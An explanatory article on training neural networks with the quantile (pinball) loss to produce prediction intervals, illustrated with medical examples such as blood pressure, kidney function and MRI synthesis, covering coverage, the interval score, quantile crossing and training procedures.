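# Quantile regression loss for prediction intervals in neural networks, and its use in reporting uncertainty in medical models

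## Point predictions and prediction intervals in medicine

Quantile regression estimates the boundaries between which an outcome is likely to fall, whereas ordinary regression estimates only the average outcome. Quantile regression can be combined with a neural network, a flexible model that learns from past cases to make predictions from inputs such as age, laboratory results or a scan. The network outputs a lower and an upper boundary for each patient when it is trained with the quantile loss, which penalizes predictions that are too low and too high by different amounts.

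Most clinical prediction models give one estimate of a patient's risk without indicating how uncertain it is, as Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. Chua, Kim and colleagues (2023) make a similar criticism of machine learning in *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare*, focusing mainly on radiology.

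Suppose a network predicts that a patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) will be 132 mmHg at the next visit, and the clinic starts treatment at 140. That prediction alone suggests leaving the patient untreated. Now suppose the network also gives a range that should contain the actual reading nine times in ten, and that the spread is roughly bell-shaped. If the range is 128 to 136, the chance of a reading at or above 140 is far below 1%, which still supports leaving the patient untreated. If the range is 108 to 158, that chance is about three in ten, and a careful clinician would probably want more readings before deciding.

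### The basic terms

The boundaries 108 and 158 are conditional quantiles. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the conditional quantile q_τ(x) is the value below which a fraction τ of outcomes fall among patients with the same inputs x. In symbols, with Y for the outcome and X for the inputs:

P(Y < q_τ(x) | X = x) = τ

Among patients with the same inputs as the second patient above, 5% would have a pressure below 108 (τ = 0.05) and 95% would have a pressure below 158 (τ = 0.95).

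A prediction interval is a range meant to contain one patient's actual outcome with a stated probability, and its endpoints can be two conditional quantiles. If α is the share of outcomes that may fall outside, half at each end, the interval runs from q_{α/2}(x) to q_{1−α/2}(x). A 90% interval has α = 0.1, so its endpoints are the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. Mayr, Hothorn and Fenske (2012), in *Prediction intervals for future BMI values of individual children*, built intervals this way for 2,007 children in a German birth cohort, predicting body mass index at about age four from data recorded by age two. They estimated the quantiles by boosting, which adds together many small regression models, but the interval is defined the same way when a neural network estimates them.

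The stated 90% is the interval's nominal level. Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and undercoverage means coverage below the nominal level. Checking coverage takes many patients, because one patient's outcome can fall inside or outside a correct 90% interval. Width is the upper boundary minus the lower one, in the units of the outcome. In the example, the first range is 8 mmHg wide and the second is 50 mmHg wide.

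Neither coverage nor width is very informative without the other. A blood pressure interval of 0 to 300 mmHg would cover practically every patient but would be useless. *Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression* (2026) reports both figures for two models, neither of which uses the quantile loss. One model's 95% intervals averaged 26 days in width and contained 97% of the true values, slightly more than they should. The other's 95% intervals averaged 22 days, but its 60% intervals contained 90% of the true values. A clinician who took that 60% at face value would have thought the intervals much less likely to contain the true value than they were.

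Marginal coverage is coverage averaged over all patients. Conditional coverage is coverage among patients with given characteristics. A patient who receives a 90% interval would reasonably expect the 90% to mean conditional coverage.

### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A prediction interval gives a range for a future patient's outcome, whereas a confidence interval gives a range for a fixed parameter such as the population mean (*Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis*, 2024). Both are written as two numbers with a percentage, so they look the same.

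Coskun (2024), in *Prediction interval*, gives artificial data that make the difference easy to calculate: ten weekly glucose results from one patient, with a mean of 4.29 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 0.16. Write m for the mean, s for the standard deviation, n for the number of results and t for a multiplier from statistical tables, here 2.26. The two 95% intervals are then:

- confidence interval for the patient's long-run average: m ± t · s · √(1/n), or 4.18 to 4.40
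- prediction interval for the next result: m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n), or 3.91 to 4.67

The extra 1 under the second root accounts for the variation of the next result itself. The confidence interval is meant only to locate the mean, so it need not contain the individual weekly values, and five of the ten lie outside it. All ten lie inside the prediction interval. With ten thousand weekly results and the same standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.003 either side of the mean, while the prediction interval would still extend about 0.31 either side.

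Residual variation also limits how narrow prediction intervals can be in models with several inputs. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) considered a model that predicts children's forced expiratory volume, the amount of air a child can blow out in a forced breath, from age, height and sex. They calculated that with 237 participants, the minimum under existing guidance, the 95% confidence interval around a child's predicted value would be 0.206 litres wide on average. They assumed a standard deviation of 0.87 litres and a model that explains 77% of the variance, which implies a residual standard deviation of about 0.42 litres. The 95% prediction interval would therefore be about 1.6 litres wide, roughly eight times the width of the confidence interval. Recruiting 694 participants would reduce every confidence interval to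 0.3 litres or less, but would barely narrow the prediction interval.

Laboratories usually estimate the glomerular filtration rate, the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, from the creatinine in a blood sample, because measuring it directly is laborious. *Quantifying Individual-Level Inaccuracy in Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation* (Shafi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compared the estimate with a direct measurement in 3,223 people. The median difference was only −0.6 mL/min/1.73 m² (95% confidence interval −1.2 to −0.2), but the errors for individuals were often much larger. Among people with an estimate of 60, the middle 95% of measured values ran from 36 to 87. Of those whose estimate lay between 45 and 59, the range for one stage of chronic kidney disease, 36% had a measured value above 60 and 20% had one below 45, so fewer than half were in the stage that their estimate indicated.

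Medical and technical writers often confuse the terms "confidence interval" and "prediction interval", and Coskun warns laboratory staff against doing so. *Factors Affecting eGFR Accuracy*, a page for clinicians from the US kidney institute (NIDDK), uses "confidence interval" for the variability between estimated and measured kidney function. This is the spread that Shafi and colleagues quantified, and describing it requires a prediction interval. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), likewise define a "confidence interval" as one that contains the true outcome. They also use α for the coverage level, so a 90% interval has α = 0.9, where most of the statistical literature would write 0.1. A reader who is unsure which kind of interval a paper reports can check what the percentage refers to. If it is the share of individual outcomes that fall inside the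 interval, then it is a prediction interval, regardless of how it is labelled.

Confusing confidence intervals with prediction intervals matters because people draw different conclusions from them. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020) reports that participants overestimated a treatment's effect, and were willing to pay more for the treatment, when they saw 95% confidence intervals instead of 95% prediction intervals. Training does not seem to prevent this error. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. These readers also overestimated treatment effects when displays showed only the precision of an average, and judged the effects more accurately when displays also showed the variability of individual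 outcomes. Both sets of experiments concerned the results of scientific studies, not a model's output for one patient, though the same error seems likely there.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of outcomes among patients with identical inputs. The glucose patient's weekly results, for example, vary between 4.11 and 4.61 mmol/L without any trend. Another year of samples would give a more precise average but would not reduce the variation from week to week. Similarly, adding more patients of the same kind does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Adding a new input might, because it changes which patients count as identical. If the blood pressure network's inputs included recent medication changes, for instance, some of the spread that had appeared random would become predictable.

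Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, which more data would reduce. Riley and colleagues built two models of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from a random 500 of them. For one patient, the small model estimated a risk of 0.24 with a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.58, from fairly low risk to very high. The large model was far more stable. Epistemic uncertainty is greatest for patients with rare combinations of characteristics, since the training data contain few people like them.

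A confidence interval around a prediction reflects only epistemic uncertainty, as Whittle and colleagues explain. A prediction interval should account for both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but whether it does depends on how the developer builds it. The two quantiles that form the interval describe the aleatoric spread, but they are estimated from a limited sample and can be inaccurate if the model was trained on too few patients.

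### Why one margin does not fit every patient

The spread of outcomes usually differs from patient to patient. Statisticians call this heteroscedasticity, and they call a constant spread homoscedasticity. In the invented example, the patient with the range 128 to 136 might have years of steady readings on an unchanged prescription, while the patient with the range 108 to 158 might have just started a new drug and take it irregularly. The network can predict 132 for both patients and be right about the average for each.

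The kidney data of Shafi and colleagues show how the spread changes with the estimate, in mL/min/1.73 m²:

| Estimated rate | Middle 50% of measured rates | Middle 80% | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 to 67 | 45 to 76 | 36 to 87 |
| 30 | 27 to 38 | 23 to 44 | 17 to 54 |

The 95% range is 51 units wide at an estimate of 60 and 37 units wide at 30, so no fixed number of units fits both. No fixed percentage fits both either, because the range extends from 40% below the estimate to 45% above it at 60, but from 43% below to 80% above at 30. Accuracy figures for kidney equations still tend to use one percentage for everyone. NIDDK reports that, for the best equations, about 90% of estimates fall within 30% of the measured value. That figure is a useful summary of an equation, but as an error margin for a patient with an estimate of 30, it does not show how far above the estimate the true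 value may be.

Mayr and colleagues faced the same problem with children's body mass index, whose distribution is skewed by an amount that changes with age. The standard approach predicts an average and puts an equal margin on each side, based on one variance for all children. They instead estimated the lower and upper bounds separately, which requires neither symmetry nor a shared variance. The resulting intervals varied in length between children and grew longer with age.

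In the blood pressure example, suppose half of a clinic's patients have the narrow spread and half the wide one, both roughly bell-shaped. A margin of 20 mmHg either side of the prediction then contains nearly all outcomes in the steady half and about 80% in the variable half, or about 90% overall. The interval has the marginal coverage stated on its label, but it is too wide for steady patients and too narrow for variable ones. A steady patient with a prediction of 132 gets an interval of 112 to 152, which extends past the 140 threshold even though the patient's own history gives little reason to expect a reading that high. A variable patient with the same prediction gets the same interval, but the chance of an outcome outside it is about 20%, twice the stated 10%.

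### Which outcomes suit the method

Quantile regression suits outcomes that vary continuously, such as pressures, concentrations, volumes, times, and the intensity of each pixel in a medical image, because the definition of a quantile assumes that some value has exactly a fraction τ of outcomes below it. This assumption can fail when many outcomes share one value. If 8% of patients spend zero days alive and out of hospital, the 0.05 quantile is zero, and no patients fall below it instead of 5%. Survival times also require methods that account for patients who are still alive when a study ends, because the data contain only a lower limit on their survival times.

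A prediction interval gives almost no information about a yes-or-no diagnosis, where the outcome can only be 0 or 1. For any patient whose risk lies between 5% and 95%, the 0.05 quantile is 0 and the 0.95 quantile is 1, so the 90% interval contains both outcomes. A probability is more useful, and developers should make sure that, for example, about 30% of the patients given a risk of 30% turn out to have the disease. A model can still put an interval around this probability, but it will be a confidence interval or its Bayesian counterpart, a credible interval, which describes how precisely the model has estimated the risk. Riley and colleagues cite the CRASH calculator for traumatic brain injury, which gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%.

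## How the quantile loss teaches a network a boundary

A loss function turns each prediction error into a number, and training adjusts a neural network's weights to minimize the average loss. The choice of loss determines what the network predicts, so the same network trained on the same patients will predict an average under one loss and a boundary under another.

For a prediction q, an outcome y and a level τ, the quantile loss is:

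- τ(y − q) if y is above q
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is at or below q

At τ = 0.95, an outcome 10 mmHg above the prediction gives a loss of 9.5, while an outcome 10 mmHg below it gives a loss of 0.5. The loss therefore penalizes underprediction 19 times as heavily as overprediction, so a high prediction minimizes the average loss. At τ = 0.05 the weights swap, and a low prediction minimizes it.

This loss is also called the pinball loss, the check function or the tick loss, and is often written in one line. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, writes it as (τ − I(u < 0))u, where u is y − q and I(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. Anyone who copies the formula into code should check that it never gives a negative number. The two-line version in Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes has y − q where it needs q − y, so a prediction that is too high would give a negative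 loss instead of a penalty. The one-line version beneath it is correct.

### Why the loss is smallest at the quantile

Take a large group of patients with identical inputs, and let F(q) be the fraction whose outcomes lie at or below q. With f for the density of outcomes, the expected loss is:

τ ∫_q^∞ (y − q) f(y) dy + (1 − τ) ∫_−∞^q (q − y) f(y) dy

Now raise q by one small unit. Every outcome above q gets closer, which saves τ per unit for a fraction 1 − F(q) of the patients. Every outcome below q gets further away, which costs 1 − τ per unit for a fraction F(q). The slope of the expected loss is the cost minus the saving:

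(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

Raising q reduces the expected loss when the fraction of outcomes below q, F(q), is less than τ, and increases it when F(q) is greater than τ. The slope of the expected loss is zero where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. Because F(q) never falls as q rises, the expected loss cannot have a second, separate minimum. The argument assumes no particular shape, such as a bell curve, for the distribution of outcomes.

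Setting τ = 0.5 gives errors in both directions the same weight, so the loss is half the absolute error and the median minimizes its average. The mean minimizes the average squared error, because the average of (y − q)² has slope 2(q − m), where m is the mean outcome, and this slope is zero at q = m. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) presents the method as an extension of least squares, from one model of the mean to a set of models for several quantiles.

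Quantiles have a practical advantage over the mean when outcomes are skewed, as many laboratory values are. Developers often train on the logarithm of such values, which keeps patients in the same order. If the 0.95 quantile of the logarithm is 2, the 0.95 quantile of the original value is therefore e², or about 7.4. Koenker points out that the same holds for any increasing transformation. It does not hold for the mean, because converting an average logarithm back gives the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean whenever outcomes vary.

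### An example with ten patients

Suppose ten patients with the same inputs had systolic pressures of 112, 118, 121, 124, 127, 130, 134, 139, 146 and 160 mmHg at their next visit. To find the 0.9 quantile, add up the loss over all ten patients for different boundaries:

| Boundary q | Loss from outcomes above q | Loss from outcomes below q | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | 25.2 | 10.7 | 35.9 |
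| 146 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 28.9 |
| 153 | 6.3 | 22.6 | 28.9 |
| 160 | 0 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| 170 | 0 | 38.9 | 38.9 |

When the boundary is between 139 and 146 mmHg, two outcomes lie above it and eight lie at or below it. Raising it by 1 mmHg reduces the loss for the two by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and increases the loss for the eight by 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the total falls by 1. Between 146 and 160, one outcome lies above the boundary and nine lie at or below it, so the reduction and the increase are both 0.9 and the total does not change. Beyond 160, all ten outcomes lie below the boundary, and each further 1 mmHg increases the total by 1.

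Every boundary between 146 and 160 mmHg therefore fits these patients equally well. Statisticians conventionally report the smallest of these values, 146. But a training procedure that moves q in small steps would stop near 146 if it started below this range and near 160 if it started above it.

The flat stretch is wide because outcomes are sparse in the tail. The median is much better determined because the two middle outcomes, 127 and 130, are only 3 mmHg apart. For any τ between 0.9 and 1, the flat stretch disappears and the loss is smallest at exactly 160, the highest outcome in the sample, but the estimate is no better. The ten patients therefore give the same boundary for τ = 0.95 as for τ = 0.99. An eleventh patient from the same population would have a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of exceeding that boundary, when the chance should be 5% for τ = 0.95 and 1% for τ = 0.99.

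Data from more patients make quantile estimates more precise, but extreme quantiles remain harder to estimate than central ones. In large samples, the standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately √(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q), where n is the number of patients and f(q) is the density of outcomes at the quantile. With 100 patients and normally distributed outcomes with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, the standard error is about 1.9 mmHg for the median, 3.2 for the 0.95 quantile and 5.6 for the 0.99 quantile. A clinical data set rarely contains 100 patients with identical inputs, so a network has to estimate quantiles using data from patients with similar inputs.

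### From one boundary to a boundary for each patient

A prediction model's boundary must change with the inputs, so a function q(x) replaces the single number q. The average loss over all patients is an average of the losses within each group of patients who share the same x. If q(x) can take any value at each x, minimizing each group's loss separately also minimizes this average. By the derivation above, each group's loss is smallest at that group's τ-quantile, so the best possible function is the conditional quantile q_τ(x).

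This is the main theoretical attraction of the quantile loss for medicine. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025), a paper on combining aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, states that for continuous outcomes, any pair of interval boundaries that minimizes the expected loss therefore has the right conditional coverage for essentially every combination of inputs. A fixed margin around an average can have the right coverage only for the population as a whole, as in the example of patients with steady and variable blood pressure.

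The method grew out of median regression. Koenker traces it to Boscovich in the 18th century and later Laplace, who fitted lines by minimizing absolute errors while requiring the errors to average zero. Edgeworth dropped this requirement in 1888. Koenker knows of nobody who considered regression for quantiles other than the median until he and Gilbert Bassett began working on it in the mid-1970s. In *Regression Quantiles* (1978), they made q(x) a linear function of the inputs and derived the large-sample distribution of the estimates, which researchers need to calculate standard errors.

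Replacing the linear function with a neural network allows curved relationships and interactions between inputs. *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Quantiles Using Neural Networks* (White, 1992) was an early study of this approach. *A Quantile Regression Neural Network Approach to Estimating the Conditional Density* (Taylor, 2000) applied it to daily exchange rates, where banks need the tails of the distribution to judge possible losses. Taylor found it a useful alternative to quantile estimates from GARCH, a standard family of models for financial volatility.

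### Gradients and outliers

Networks usually train by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. For a single patient, the slope of the quantile loss with respect to the prediction is −τ when the outcome is above the prediction and 1 − τ when it is below. An outcome above therefore pushes the prediction up with strength τ, and an outcome below pushes it down with strength 1 − τ. At τ = 0.95, one outcome above the predicted boundary balances 19 below it.

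The gradient of the quantile loss with respect to the prediction does not depend on the size of the miss. An outcome 100 mmHg above the boundary produces the same gradient as one 2 mmHg above it, whereas under squared error its gradient would be 50 times as large. This makes the quantile loss robust to outlying outcomes. If a clerk entered the reading of 160 in the ten-patient example as 260, the mean would rise from 131.1 to 141.1, but the median would stay the same and 146 would still minimize the loss at τ = 0.9. In general, changing outcomes on either side of a quantile leaves it unchanged as long as none of them crosses it.

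The protection is weaker for the extreme quantiles that form a prediction interval. With ten patients, the estimate at τ = 0.95 is the highest outcome, so the clerk's error moves it from 160 to 260. In a large data set, the upper boundary stays among the correct outcomes only while wrongly high outcomes make up less than 1 − τ of the total, which is 5% at τ = 0.95. If 3% of outcomes were far too high, the fitted 0.95 boundary would be at about the 0.98 quantile of the correct outcomes, which is roughly 6 mmHg too high for a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 15.

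Outlying inputs are a separate problem. In a linear model, the gradient for each weight is the gradient for the prediction multiplied by the value of the input. If someone enters a body weight of 80 kg as 800, that patient's influence on the corresponding model weight becomes ten times as large, even though the gradient for the prediction stays the same size. *Beta Quantile Regression for Robust Estimation of Uncertainty* (Akrami, Zamzam and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that a single badly placed data point can force all the fitted quantile lines to pass through it.

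Their remedy replaces the quantile loss ρ with a quantity equivalent to (1 − e^(−βρ))/β. For small errors this is almost the same as ρ, but for large ones it levels off at 1/β, so a patient with a very large loss has almost no influence on training. The developer chooses β, and higher values discount outliers more heavily.

They tested the altered loss on a network that predicts one type of brain MRI scan (T2-weighted) from another (T1-weighted), with outputs at the 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles. The training data included scans of people with and without brain lesions, and the scans with lesions served as the outliers. They also trained a reference network on the lesion-free scans alone. The quantiles from the ordinary loss differed from the reference network's by a mean squared error of 0.0097, and those from the altered loss by 0.0013. A simpler method that leaves out the training examples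 with the largest losses did nearly as well, at 0.0015.

These results show that outliers can distort the fitted quantiles and that discounting them can undo much of the distortion. Whether to discount outliers depends on who they are. A hospital that scans brains is likely to care most about patients with lesions, and a network trained to disregard them may give them intervals suited to healthy people. The altered loss is also no longer minimized exactly at the τ-quantile, and Akrami and colleagues report image errors but not coverage. If the outliers are data-entry mistakes, correcting the inputs before training seems safer.

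### The interval score

Let l be the network's lower boundary, with τ = α/2, and u its upper boundary, with τ = 1 − α/2. The sum of their two losses turns out to be a familiar measure of interval quality, the interval score:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The distance is zero when the outcome is inside the interval. The score is in the units of the outcome, and lower is better. For a 90% interval, each mmHg of width adds 1 to the score, and each mmHg by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20. For a 99% interval, each mmHg outside adds 200. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) recommends scores of this kind for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths.

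To prove that the two losses add up to α/2 times the interval score, consider where the outcome can fall:

- **Inside the interval.** The lower boundary's loss is (α/2)(y − l) and the upper boundary's is (α/2)(u − y). They add up to (α/2)(u − l).
- **Below the interval.** The lower boundary's loss is (1 − α/2)(l − y) and the upper boundary's is (α/2)(u − y). They add up to (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y).
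- **Above the interval.** By the same algebra, the sum is (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u).

Dividing each sum by α/2 gives the interval score. Azizi and colleagues average the two losses instead of adding them, so their version of the identity has α/4 in place of α/2.

For the blood pressure interval of 108 to 158, a reading of 165 gives a loss of 0.05 × 57 = 2.85 at the lower boundary and 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 at the upper boundary, for a total of 9.5. The interval score is 50 + 20 × 7 = 190, and multiplying it by 0.05 gives the same total.

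Training on the two losses therefore balances the width of the interval against the outcomes that fall outside it. Raising the upper boundary by 1 mmHg adds 1 point to every patient's score and takes 20 points off the score of each patient whose outcome lies above it. This lowers the total score as long as more than one patient in 20 lies above the boundary, so the best upper boundary leaves 5% of outcomes above it. By the same reasoning, the best lower boundary leaves 5% of outcomes below it.

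Because the score accounts for both width and misses, it is harder to game than either measure alone. Even choosing the narrowest intervals with 90% marginal coverage can go wrong, as an example from Azizi and colleagues shows. Rescaled to blood pressure, it has two equally large groups, one with outcomes spread evenly up to 10 mmHg either side of the prediction and one with outcomes spread evenly up to 20 mmHg either side:

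| Method | Width, steady group | Width, variable group | Average width | Coverage, steady group | Coverage, variable group | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles | 18 | 36 | 27 | 90% | 90% | 28.5 |
| Narrower on average | 20 | 32 | 26 | 100% | 80% | 30 |

Both methods cover 90% of patients overall. The second achieves a smaller average width by giving variable patients intervals that miss one outcome in five. The interval score correctly ranks the true quantiles as better, because the penalty for the extra misses in the variable group exceeds the reduction in width.

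A model can also score better than another even though its coverage is further from the nominal level. Bracher and colleagues examined two models, SARIMA and KCDE, that forecast influenza activity in the United States in the 2016/2017 season. SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes, and KCDE's covered all of them. SARIMA was closer to the nominal level, but the two models' intervals had similar widths and KCDE had fewer penalties for misses. On a weighted version of the score that combines 11 intervals with the median, where lower is better, KCDE averaged 0.25 percentage points and SARIMA 0.35. A comparison of models therefore needs coverage and width as well as the score, because the score alone is not enough to tell whether a model's intervals cover the stated percentage of outcomes.

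### What changes with a finite number of patients

The derivation of the quantile and the result about conditional coverage apply to the expected loss, which is an average over an unlimited number of patients, but training can minimize only the average loss over the patients in the data set.

For a linear model with an intercept, Koenker shows that the fraction of training outcomes strictly below the fitted boundary normally lies between τ − p/n and τ, where p is the number of coefficients and n is the number of patients. With 10 coefficients, 500 patients and τ = 0.95, the fraction is between 93% and 95%. This limit applies only to the patients used to fit the boundary, not to new ones.

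A large network can make the problem extreme. If it has enough weights to pass both boundaries through every training outcome, the training loss is zero and every training patient's interval has zero width, yet the intervals may be useless for anyone else. The population result gives no guarantee for a finite sample. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that undercoverage can arise even when a linear model has the correct form and is fitted to far more patients than it has coefficients.

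## Designing and training the network

The developer first chooses which quantiles the network will predict. A 90% interval needs the levels 0.05 and 0.95, and a third output at 0.5 gives the median, which can serve as the point prediction. Training the network to predict the boundaries as well does not seem to make the point prediction less accurate. Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2019), in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, trained three-output networks on four real data sets, and the medians were about as accurate as predictions from networks trained on absolute error alone.

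A finer grid of levels, such as every 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, gives several intervals at once and an approximate probability for any threshold. If a patient's 0.70 quantile is 138 mmHg and the 0.75 quantile is 141, a straight line between them puts 140 at a level of about 0.73, so the chance of a reading at or above 140 is about 27%. The pre-trained model for tabular data in *TabICLv2* (2026) joins predicted quantiles with straight lines in this way and adds exponential curves, whose shape is assumed, beyond the outermost levels. Without such a rule, a network trained for fixed levels generally needs retraining before it can predict a new one, as *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) points out.

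Extreme quantiles are hard to estimate from small data sets. With 500 patients, about 25 outcomes lie beyond each boundary of a 90% interval, but only two or three lie beyond each boundary of a 99% interval. The network would have to learn from those two or three how the boundary changes with age, medication and every other input. An 80% or 90% interval is usually more realistic for a data set of this size.

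### One network or several

The simplest design is a separate network for each quantile level. Each network can stop training at its own best point, but their predictions may be inconsistent with one another. A single network with several outputs shares its hidden layers between the levels, so it trains only once. This design also works with existing models. Kivaranovic and colleagues used a network already trained on ordinary photographs to extract features from hand X-rays, then trained a small three-output network on those features.

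A third design feeds τ into the network as an extra input. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, call this simultaneous quantile regression. During training, the program draws a random τ between 0 and 1 for each patient in each batch and applies the quantile loss at that level. The trained network can then predict any quantile.

This flexibility makes the task harder, because the network has to estimate every quantile instead of two or three. Only a tenth of the random draws of τ fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, so the network gets little training on the tails. In *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024) compared the designs on 12 data sets with a target of 90% coverage. Networks with two fixed outputs came within 2.5 percentage points of the target on all 12, while simultaneous quantile regression did so on nine. One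 network with fixed outputs therefore seems the better default for a single 90% interval. Feeding in τ makes more sense when users will ask for levels that the developer cannot foresee.

### Quantile crossing

Quantile crossing occurs when a predicted lower quantile exceeds a predicted higher one, for example when a network predicts 141 mmHg at τ = 0.05 and 139 mmHg at τ = 0.95. Estimated quantiles can cross, unlike true ones, because the loss scores each level separately. Neighbouring levels on a fine grid are the most likely to cross, since their true values are close together. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz found that learning all levels jointly greatly reduces crossing, but *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) notes that it can still occur.

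The easiest remedy for crossed quantiles is to sort the predictions after training, which never increases the loss. The quantile loss can be written as τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0), and swapping two crossed predictions leaves the sum of the second terms unchanged. The sum of the first terms falls by the difference between the levels times the size of the crossing. In the example, swapping 141 and 139 reduces the loss by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, whatever the outcome. But the sorted interval is only 2 mmHg wide, which is implausibly narrow for blood pressure. Developers should count the crossings before sorting, because each one marks a patient for whom the network has estimated the quantiles badly.

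**Predicting non-negative gaps.** The network can instead output one quantile and its distances to the others, so the quantiles cannot cross. *Probabilistic wind power forecasting resilient to missing values* (2023) starts from the lowest quantile and adds a non-negative gap for each higher one. The network in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) starts from a central value, which seems safer because the data determine the centre of a distribution better than its tail.

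Kivaranovic and colleagues keep the gaps non-negative with max(0, z), which allows a gap of exactly zero. When z is negative for a patient, the gradient is also zero, so training on that patient's outcome cannot directly widen the gap. The softplus function, ln(1 + e^z), avoids this because its value and gradient are always positive.

A third remedy adds a penalty to the loss that grows when quantiles cross. *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation* (2019) proposes a smooth penalty. For networks that take τ as an input, *Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Process with Deep ReQU Neural Networks* (2022) penalizes the network wherever its prediction falls as τ rises. A penalty discourages crossing in the training patients, but quantiles can still cross for new patients, and the developer has to choose the penalty's weight.

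Networks that take τ as an input can also be designed so that their predicted quantiles never cross. *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network* (2024) describes a design by Cannon that constrains the network so that its output cannot fall as τ rises. *Deep Non-Crossing Quantiles through the Partial Derivative* (2022) achieves the same by modelling the slope of the prediction with respect to τ and keeping that slope positive with softplus.

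### Training and stopping

The following pseudocode trains a three-output network for a 90% interval. QL is the quantile loss, a batch is the group of patients used to adjust the weights once, and an epoch is one pass through all the training patients.

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch of training patients (x, y):
        m, a, b = network(x)
        median  = m
        lower   = m - softplus(a)
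        upper   = m + softplus(b)
        loss    = mean( QL(y, lower, 0.05)
                      + QL(y, median, 0.5)
                      + QL(y, upper, 0.95) )
        adjust the weights to reduce the loss
    compute the same loss on held-out patients
    if it is the lowest so far, save the weights
    if it has not improved for 50 epochs, stop
restore the saved weights
```

Standardizing the outcome, by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation, helps training. Softplus of zero is about 0.7, so a new network then starts with boundaries roughly 0.7 standard deviations from the median. If the outcome were left in mmHg, the boundaries would start about 0.7 mmHg from the median, and training would need many more steps to widen them. Reversing the standardization after prediction returns the quantiles to their original units.

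The held-out loss is needed because overfitting does not show in the training loss. Both losses fall at first. The training loss then keeps falling, while the held-out loss levels off and rises because the network has begun to fit its interval boundaries to individual training outcomes. The intervals become narrower, but more held-out outcomes fall outside them, and the penalty for these misses outweighs the reduction in width.

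The total held-out loss can fall even as the boundary predictions get worse, because a small improvement in the median can outweigh the change. If outcomes are normally distributed and the network predicts all three quantiles correctly, the median contributes about 66% of the total and each boundary about 17%. Plotting the three losses separately shows when the boundaries get worse, and a developer who cares mainly about the interval can use the sum of the two boundary losses to decide when to stop training.

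The number of epochs to wait before stopping, called the patience, is a matter of judgement. *Deep Non-Crossing Quantiles through the Partial Derivative* uses 200. Longer patience takes more computing time but makes it less likely that a chance fluctuation will end training early, which is a risk when few held-out outcomes lie near the boundaries. Kivaranovic and colleagues instead chose the number of epochs by cross-validation, which divides the training patients into parts and holds out each part in turn. This suits small data sets because every patient contributes to both training and checking. With either method, the patients used to choose the stopping point should not also be in the calibration set that later corrects the intervals.

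### Predicting a mean and a variance

Instead of quantiles, a network can output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each patient and treat the outcome as normally distributed. Training then minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which apart from a constant is:

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

*Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) explains that a larger predicted variance reduces the first term of the loss, the penalty for errors, but increases the second. For a Gaussian output with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the 90% prediction interval is μ ± 1.645σ.

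Assuming a normal distribution uses the data more efficiently when outcomes are normal, because every outcome helps to estimate the standard deviation σ. For 100 patients with identical inputs and a σ of 15 mmHg, the standard error of the estimated 0.95 quantile is about 2.3 mmHg with this assumption and 3.2 mmHg without it.

The disadvantage of using a normal distribution is that the interval is always symmetric and outliers widen it. In the earlier example of ten patients, the clerk's recording of 160 as 260 raises the best-fitting σ from 13.5 to 40.8 and changes the interval from 109–153 to 74–208. The error is in the upper tail, but it also lowers the lower boundary by 35 mmHg. With the quantile loss, the error would still move the upper boundary in such a small sample, but the lower one would stay at 112. Pourkamali-Anaraki replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution, whose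 heavier tails can accommodate extreme values without a large increase in spread. The network then needs a third output for the heaviness of the tails. In his experiments, this gave narrower intervals than the normal distribution while maintaining proper coverage.

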